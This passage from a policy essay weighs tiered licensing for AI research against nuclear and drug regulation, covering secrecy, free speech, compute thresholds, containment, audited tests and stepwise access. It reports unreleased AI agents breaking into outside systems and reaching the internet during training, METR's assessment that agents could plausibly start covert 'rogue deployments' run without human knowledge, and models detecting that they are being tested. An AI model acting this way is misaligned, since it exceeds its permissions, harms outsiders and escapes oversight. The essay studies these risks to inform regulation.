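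Their historical example is the physicist Leo Szilard, who persuaded colleagues to withhold nuclear results before and during the Second World War. One of the withheld results showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists measured graphite wrongly, turned to heavy water instead and never obtained enough of it.

The Atomic Energy Act made some nuclear information secret from the moment of its creation, even if a university scientist produced it without government help. The same Act requires the NRC to regulate research reactors as little as it safely can. Congress therefore treated research facilities leniently but some research findings very strictly. A regulator that sorts AI experiments only by the worst accident they could cause would miss the danger posed by their findings.

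Secrecy would be harder to enforce for AI than for nuclear weapons, because a bomb-maker needs scarce materials as well as knowledge, while a programmer can try out a leaked algorithm on rented computers. Mark and Scher accept that enforcement would be extremely difficult.

#### Code, weights and free speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech, which may include computer code. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to publish an encryption program. A federal court agreed that the code was speech. An appeals court did not extend this protection to object code, the version a machine reads.

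Mark and Scher infer from this that the Constitution probably protects training algorithms, which people write, read and discuss, but not weights, which mainly instruct a machine. The distinction is plausible but far from settled. The Bernstein case does not bind other courts, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether software is speech. Researchers who study how models work might object that they share weights for colleagues to examine, much as other scientists share data.

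Courts are most suspicious of prior restraints, which block material before it is published. In the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, the Supreme Court let newspapers publish secret documents about the Vietnam War. The government had not shown that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. Mark and Scher think AI secrecy rules would face the same test. In 1979 a judge did stop a magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material.

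Mark and Scher wrote that AI had not yet caused the kind of destruction that would help the government meet this test. The break-ins of 2026 are better evidence that models can harm outsiders, but the damage was limited, and a paper describing an algorithm is at least one step further from harm.

Licensing should be easier to defend in court. Courts can uphold a licensing system that affects speech if the agency has clear standards, decides promptly, has to justify a refusal and allows appeals to a court. Courts are also more lenient when a rule concerns what software does rather than the ideas it expresses. One court upheld an indictment for illegally exporting software that simulated nuclear reactions.

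This line is hard to draw for AI models because they act largely by producing text. A rule against giving instructions for a biological weapon restricts the content of that text, so the government might have to show that the rule was narrow and served a compelling purpose. Mark and Scher think the government could show this, citing a 2010 decision in which the Supreme Court let it ban people from training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution.

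If they are right, a law that controls the training and release of powerful models would be much more likely to survive a court challenge than one that controls what researchers publish. This would favour lighter rules for sharing methods, though not necessarily for universities that train powerful models. Mark and Scher say licensing would have to cover those universities as well.

#### Whether an agency could keep up

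Congress would have to create the system, because the Supreme Court now expects clear legislation before an agency regulates something of major economic or political importance. The agency would then have to write its rules. Mark and Scher allow up to 90 days for a first White House review, usually 30 to 60 for public comment and up to 90 for a final review, for a total of up to 240 days, not counting the time needed to write the rule and answer the comments. Approval for the forms that developers must fill in could take another 208 days before a final 60-day review.

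Some supporters of separate licenses want Congress to exempt the licensing agency from much of the usual rulemaking process. Such exemptions are common. A 2012 government survey found that agencies issued about a third of federal rules without advance notice. But public comments can reveal problems that officials have missed, and skipping them does not always save time, as the FDA found with its manufacturing exemption for phase 1 drugs.

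### Cost, competition and expertise

Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that licensing could slow useful work, including research on making AI safer. Belfield replies that only a few companies carry out frontier training runs, perhaps once or twice a year, and that compliance would cost little compared with training. This is a reasonable answer to concerns about paperwork but not about delay, which could cost a company far more if competitors release their models first. Salvador would reduce the delay by having the agency and the developer plan the safety tests during training. Neither Belfield's argument nor Salvador's proposal helps an outside researcher who wants to experiment on a finished frontier model and has no legal department.

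Strict rules can also protect large companies from competition. Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies to help smaller developers comply. Belfield argues that start-ups cannot afford frontier training runs anyway, but this is less convincing at a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which a well-funded start-up could cross. Hassabis's plan carries a different risk, because the leading companies would fund the standards body and help design its first tests. He would put independent experts and supporters of open models on its board, and wants the body to develop its own secret tests later.

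A regulator with too few experts may have to trust whatever developers tell it. Anderljung and colleagues recommend hiring more specialists, rotating staff between roles and making officials wait before they take jobs in the industry. The regulator would also need enough people to watch the work instead of only reading the records, which was the NRC's weakness at NIST's reactor.

The most serious practical difficulty is that there is no agreed test for whether a model is safe. Two of the five main challenges Salvador lists are writing a complete set of safety requirements and finding reliable experiments to check them. The lack of a test is also a legal problem, because courts can overturn an agency's decision as "arbitrary" if the agency can't give a reasonable basis for failing a model. Supporters reply that governments should invest in better tests now, so that they are ready when licensing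 becomes necessary.

A development licence could at first require only that a developer protect its model weights, isolate its tests from the internet, monitor its agents and record incidents. Inspectors can check these measures even if they can't tell whether the model itself is safe.

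## Six kinds of AI work sorted by the nuclear and drug criteria

Nuclear regulators, drug regulators and the first AI laws have drawn their lines in different ways:

| Line | Criterion | Duties in the lightest tier | What moves work upward | How the line was strained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC research and commercial licences | Purpose | Permit, accident analysis, licensed operators | Devoting over 75% of costs to sales, or over 50% to selling energy | Two identical reactors can need different licences |
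| NRC research reactors and testing facilities | Hazard | The same | A possible public dose above 1 rem | SL-1 killed three operators, whom a public dose limit would not count |
| Energy Department test reactors | Purpose | Safety analyses and a readiness review | Selling power commercially | Some companies plan to turn their test reactors into commercial ones |
| GLP | Reliance | Laws on staff safety, animals and dangerous materials | A plan to submit the study to the FDA | Good records did not settle the dispute over BPA |
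| Making drugs for human trials | Exposure | A general duty of good practice, and FDA power to stop the trial | Supplying the drug for phase 2 or 3 | Properly made drugs harmed volunteers in London and Rennes |
| EU AI Act | Purpose and market placement | None under the Act | Release and, on some readings, internal use | Unreleased models broke into outside systems |
| California and New York | Hazard, estimated from training compute | None under these laws | More than 10²⁶ operations | Distillation can produce a capable model below the threshold |

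The lightest tier in every nuclear and drug row still carries some duties, whereas in the AI rows a developer outside the law's scope must follow only general laws, such as those against hacking.

### The six examples

Suppose an AI regulator has three tiers:

- **Light.** The developer meets a few basic duties and needs nobody's permission.
- **Middle.** The developer also registers the work, contains and monitors the model, and keeps records that an inspector can check.
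- **Strict.** An outside reviewer must also agree before the work starts or expands.

The four criteria would then sort the examples like this:

| Work | Purpose | Hazard | Reliance | Exposure | Resulting tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small experiment on a toy model | Light | Light | Usually light | Light | Light |
| Frontier training run | Usually strict | Strict | Strict for tests that support a release | Light if sealed | Strict |
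| Further training for new skills | Unclear | Depends on the skills | Strict for tests that support a release | Light if sealed | Middle, or strict for dangerous skills |
| Test of an unreleased agent with outside connections | Light | Strict | Strict | Strict | Strict |
| Internal deployment of that agent for AI research | Unclear | Strict | Strict if it helps to judge other models | Seems light | Strict, with repeated reviews |
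| University modifying an open-weight model | Light | Depends on the change | Usually light | Light until publication | Light for most changes, strict for publishing dangerous ones |

#### A small experiment on a toy model

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained language models with as few as 4 million parameters, each in under an hour on a single chip. Training the smallest on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, takes about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations, or one 50-billionth of the American thresholds. A model this small could not carry out a hacking task.

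All four criteria point to the light tier, but that could change if someone relies on the results. Suppose a company shows that a monitoring method works on toy models, then cites this as a reason to trust a frontier model. The experiment is still harmless, but a wrong conclusion could lead to harm later. The company should have to keep full records and repeat the test on the larger model.

#### A frontier training run

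Suppose a company spends $170 million on a training run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. Under the purpose criterion, the company would face strict rules if it planned to sell the model, but a government laboratory that did the same run for science would face light ones. Both would face the same rules under the hazard criterion. Nobody can be sure what the most capable model yet will be able to do, so a regulator would have to assume that it could be dangerous.

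Judged by exposure alone, training would get lighter rules, because nobody outside the company needs any contact with a model in training. But OpenAI's agents reached the internet during training runs, and a thief could copy the weights. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). The strict tier seems right, though the review would have to concentrate on security and containment because there is no model to test before the run.

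#### Further training for new skills

The company then trains the finished model to find flaws in software, using perhaps 1% as much compute. This could be research or product development, and the small amount of compute is a poor guide to the hazard. Figures that OpenAI released in November suggest that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, barely differ in the quality of their initial training. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) concludes that OpenAI's progress over that period came almost entirely from later training and the shift to models that reason before answering.

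The hazard depends on the skill being trained, and training a model to break into networks is more dangerous than training it to write better poems. Under Section 50.59 of the NRC's rules, a reactor operator evaluates each change and asks permission only for the significant ones. An AI developer could likewise run a fixed set of tests after each round of training and ask for a review if a dangerous ability had improved.

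However, a research reactor's staff evaluate about five such changes a year, while an AI developer may change an internal model every day. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes a hypothetical company that assesses a system in January and keeps adjusting it until March. Each change seems minor, but together they may transform what the system can do. The developer should therefore compare each version with the last one a reviewer examined, not with the previous day's version.

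#### A test of an unreleased agent with outside connections

Next, the company turns the model into an agent, gives it internet access and tests whether it can break into a practice target. The purpose is research, probably safety research, which would put the test in a light tier. The other three criteria would put it in a stricter one, because the agent is capable, it can reach outsiders, and the company will use the results to choose safeguards. After the break-ins of 2026, the testers' good intentions are a weak reason to choose the light tier.

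The same test in a sealed environment would fit the middle tier, with inspectors checking the seal. The company would then have a reason to learn as much as it could offline before asking for a connection.

#### Internal deployment of that agent for AI research

The company now gives the agent to its own researchers, who use it to write code, run experiments and help design the next model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that the most advanced systems will be deployed first inside the companies that build them. They can stay there for months. Pistillo notes that OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 six months before the public did.

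The agent can't be clearly classified by purpose because it does both research and routine work. Internal agents often have fewer safeguards and more access than the versions customers get, so exposure may not be as light as employee-only use suggests. Kwon and Casper say this access could include permission to change experimental code and start training runs. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that two researchers, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, said that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed".

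The best outside evidence comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In February and March 2026 it examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to find out whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not make it highly robust against countermeasures. METR expected that to become substantially easier within months. It did not report finding a rogue deployment in progress.

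The reliance criterion also matters if the agent writes or grades the safety tests for its successor, because a fault in the agent could then affect the decision to release another model. The EU's code of practice already asks companies to report whether they have used a model to develop, oversee or evaluate others, according to Pistillo.

All this supports the strict tier, but it is hard to say when the review should happen. California and New York expect large developers to review their risk assessments before using a frontier model "extensively internally". Kwon and Casper point out that neither state defines "extensively", and that experimental use may turn into dependence without a clear moment of deployment.

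Permissions would make a better trigger for review. A review could be required before an agent is allowed to change production code, start a training run or use the internet without a person approving each action. Somebody has to grant those permissions, and the company's computers can record when. Since the agent will keep changing, the reviewer should also return every few months. METR designed its assessment to cover each company periodically instead of waiting for a release.

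#### A university modifying a powerful open-weight model

Finally, a university team downloads a model with public weights and retrains it. The model can be large. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, studied open-weight models with up to a trillion parameters. If the team removes the model's safeguards to study them, the result may be as dangerous as a company's internal model.

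But anyone else could download the same model and do the same thing, so strict rules for this team would make the public only slightly safer. Strict rules make more sense if the team adds a dangerous skill that the original lacks. The middle tier's containment and monitoring would then be reasonable while the team works on the model. A review should come before the team publishes the new weights, because publication exposes everyone and nobody can undo it. Most university projects would do neither and could stay in the light tier.

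### A consequence limit from the nuclear industry

The NRC's 1 rem limit works because an applicant can estimate the dose before building the reactor. An AI regulator would need a number that developers could estimate just as early. One candidate is perplexity. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposes that developers compare their models' perplexity and use it in shared safety standards.

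Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after its initial training. If *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, then over *N* tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Raising that probability to one in four lowers the perplexity to 4, so lower is better.

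Unlike training compute, perplexity reflects better algorithms as well as more chips. According to earlier research that Lourie and colleagues rely on, models trained on the same data tend to have similar abilities if they have the same perplexity. But companies use different data and divide text into tokens differently, which makes their models' perplexities hard to compare.

Perplexity also doesn't reflect the abilities a model gains in later training. Ivanov analysed 19 open-weight models and found that, at a fixed perplexity, their scores on an index of abilities rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. If closed models followed the same pattern, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. A company could also cheat the cap. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never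 produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable.

The larger problem is that perplexity measures ability, while the NRC's limit is on harm. A closer equivalent to 1 rem would limit the damage an agent could do if it misused every permission it had. An agent could do little damage with a read-only copy of some code and no network connection, but a great deal with an administrator's password. A developer can list an agent's permissions before a run, just as a reactor operator can list the material in the core.

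The list would not include flaws that nobody knows about. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) can't rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety. A limit on permissions would therefore need to be combined with live monitoring.

### Recorded and audited tests from drug safety

Under a rule modelled on GLP, engineers could try fifty versions of a safety test without formalities. Stricter rules would cover tests the company planned to cite when it asked to release a model or give it more access. For each of these tests, the company would have to write the plan beforehand, keep the full transcripts, and have someone outside the project check the report against the transcripts. It would also have to list every such test, so that it could not run one repeatedly and submit only the best result.

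Outsiders currently get much less. California and New York receive summaries of companies' internal risk assessments but not the underlying data, according to Kwon and Casper. In the EU, developers have to submit detailed reports on a model only when they place it on the market. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that companies should report specific information about internal models, some to the public and some only to regulators.

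METR got much better access, including the models' unedited reasoning. But it let any company withdraw silently partway through, and noted redactions only if it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions. To its credit, METR discloses that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies. A drug laboratory that refuses an FDA inspection can't use its study to support an application, but METR had no comparable penalty to impose. Audits of AI tests will probably stay weak until a company needs a good result to proceed.

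### Stepwise exposure from human trials

A developer could widen an agent's access in steps, the way a drug company raises a dose. The agent might start in a sealed environment, then work for a few employees with read-only access, and then use the internet with a person approving each action. Staff would review the logs before each increase in access. A single unauthorised action against an outsider would stop the work.

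The number of runs needed at each step depends on how rare the failure is. If an agent misbehaves with probability *p* in each run, independently of the others, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* runs is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A developer would need 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens in one run in five, roughly the rate for Mythos 5 in AISI's test. It would need about 70,000 runs to have the same chance of seeing a failure that happens in one run in 23,500, the rate in Anthropic's first review of its records.

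AI developers have the advantage of being able to run a short test 70,000 times, whereas no drug company could put that many people in a phase 1 trial. However, runs on the same task are not fully independent, and models sometimes detect that they are in a simulation. Small steps would catch common failures quickly but could easily miss rare ones, which matter more once a company is running thousands of agents.

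### Minimum duties for all work

The IAEA does not let anyone waive a safety requirement for a research reactor, however small. A sensible minimum for AI would require an organisation to name a responsible person, know which models it is running, be able to stop them, and report any harm to outsiders.

These duties should apply to the organisation and not to each experiment, because separate paperwork for each run would take longer than the research. Lourie and colleagues, for example, had to try 256 combinations of training settings at each model size to get an accurate result.

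Developers of large models should also have to register. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem: a regulator can demand documents only from companies the law covers, but needs those documents to find out which companies it covers. New York's registration rule partly solves this by identifying the companies, but it doesn't identify their internal models.

Kwon and Casper contrast AI with nuclear plants, which have inspectors on site, and with drug trials, whose plans the FDA sees before they start. The comparison is fair for frontier models, but it does not hold for the lighter tiers of either industry. Inspectors visit Reed College's reactor only every two years, and a discovery laboratory need not show the FDA its experiments. Toy models need no more oversight than a college reactor or a discovery laboratory.

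### How AI differs from reactors and drugs

#### Abilities are hard to calculate in advance

Engineers can calculate how much radioactive material a reactor will contain before anyone builds it. The nearest equivalent in AI is a scaling law, which researchers fit to small models and use to predict larger ones. A common form is:

loss = *ε* + *a*/*p*^α + *b*/*d*^β

Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, *p* is the number of parameters and *d* is the amount of training data. The term *ε* is the error that would remain however large the model became. Researchers estimate the other constants from experiments.

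Lourie and colleagues fitted such a law to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and used it to predict the loss of a model with 268 million. The prediction was accurate when they tried 256 combinations of settings at each size, but no law was visible when they tried only 4. When they extended the law much further, estimates from different samples of runs diverged because small errors in *ε* dominated.

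Even an accurate prediction of a model's loss is little help in predicting its specific skills. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed existing data and found that performance on tasks closely followed a simple trend in only 39% of cases. On some tests, models do no better than chance until developers train them with a great deal of compute (*Signal and Noise*, 2025). A regulator who wants to know whether the next model will be able to break into a bank's computer systems can't get a reliable answer from small experiments.

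This seriously weakens tiering by hazard for frontier models but hardly affects it for toy models. A regulator can compare a small new model with similar ones that people have used for years without serious harm. The light tier could cover work that stays within that experience. A model likely to go beyond it would start in the strict tier and stay there until tests justified moving it down.

#### Models can be copied

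A reactor licence covers one reactor at one site, but an AI company can turn a model it has assessed into many variants, which then change separately. For models that stay on a company's servers, this mainly means that the duty to protect the weights has to start earlier, during training, and that each variant needs its own record.

Copying undermines tiered rules more when a model's weights are public. The NRC can tighten the rules for a small reactor later, but no regulator can do the same for a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Publishing a powerful model therefore needs a stricter review than using it inside a university.

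#### The research output may be the product

A promising compound takes years to become a medicine, but a model trained as an experiment can be put to use the day its training ends. For example, according to Mills, a version of Claude that Anthropic had not released helped one of the company's mathematicians prove the Riemann hypothesis.

Mills also reports that people at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, because many employees thought them too dangerous to release. If the companies did this, their most capable models might always count as research. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, similarly argues that safeguards must cover risky uses that are not public.

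This makes the purpose criterion nearly useless for powerful models. It barely affects the hazard and exposure criteria, because a regulator can apply both without deciding whether a model is a product.

#### The same machines serve both uses

This is also true of reactors that both teach students and sell isotopes, but a reactor's hazard hardly depends on the customer. The jobs in a data centre, however, differ enormously. Lourie and colleagues estimate that training one model with a billion parameters takes as much compute as training 65,536 models with 4 million parameters each.

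A regulator therefore can't assign a whole data centre to one tier. It would have to sort individual jobs, using the operator's records of what ran and on how many chips. It also couldn't exempt all experiments, because together they cost more than the final training run. The exemption would need to limit the size of each run and the ability of the model it starts from. Runs that pass weights to one another should count as one, or a company could divide a frontier run into many small "experiments". These complications affect where the line should fall, but they don't weaken the case for having one.

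#### Small experiments can make later models more dangerous

Researchers took nearly three years to settle where to put normalisation layers, the parts of a network that keep its internal numbers in a workable range. Lourie and colleagues reached the same answer using small models, for about the cost of a few billion-parameter runs. The finding is harmless, but similar work could make powerful models much cheaper to train, which is the kind of advance that Mark and Scher compare to nuclear science.

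Small experiments work best for testing changes to a model's design. When researchers change the training data, loss stops being a reliable guide to ability, so small experiments are less useful for predicting what a large model will do.

This weakens tiering more than the shared machines do, because an experiment can meet every criterion for the light tier and still add to the danger. But strict rules for small experiments would be almost impossible to enforce when a run takes under an hour on one chip, and they would burden safety researchers too. It makes more sense to apply strict rules once someone uses the method on a large model, much as the FDA leaves discovery research alone and reviews a drug before the first volunteer takes it. That works only while dangerous models still need large training runs. If a new method let a small run produce a dangerous model, that run would also qualify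 for the light tier, unless the regulator had lowered the threshold in time.
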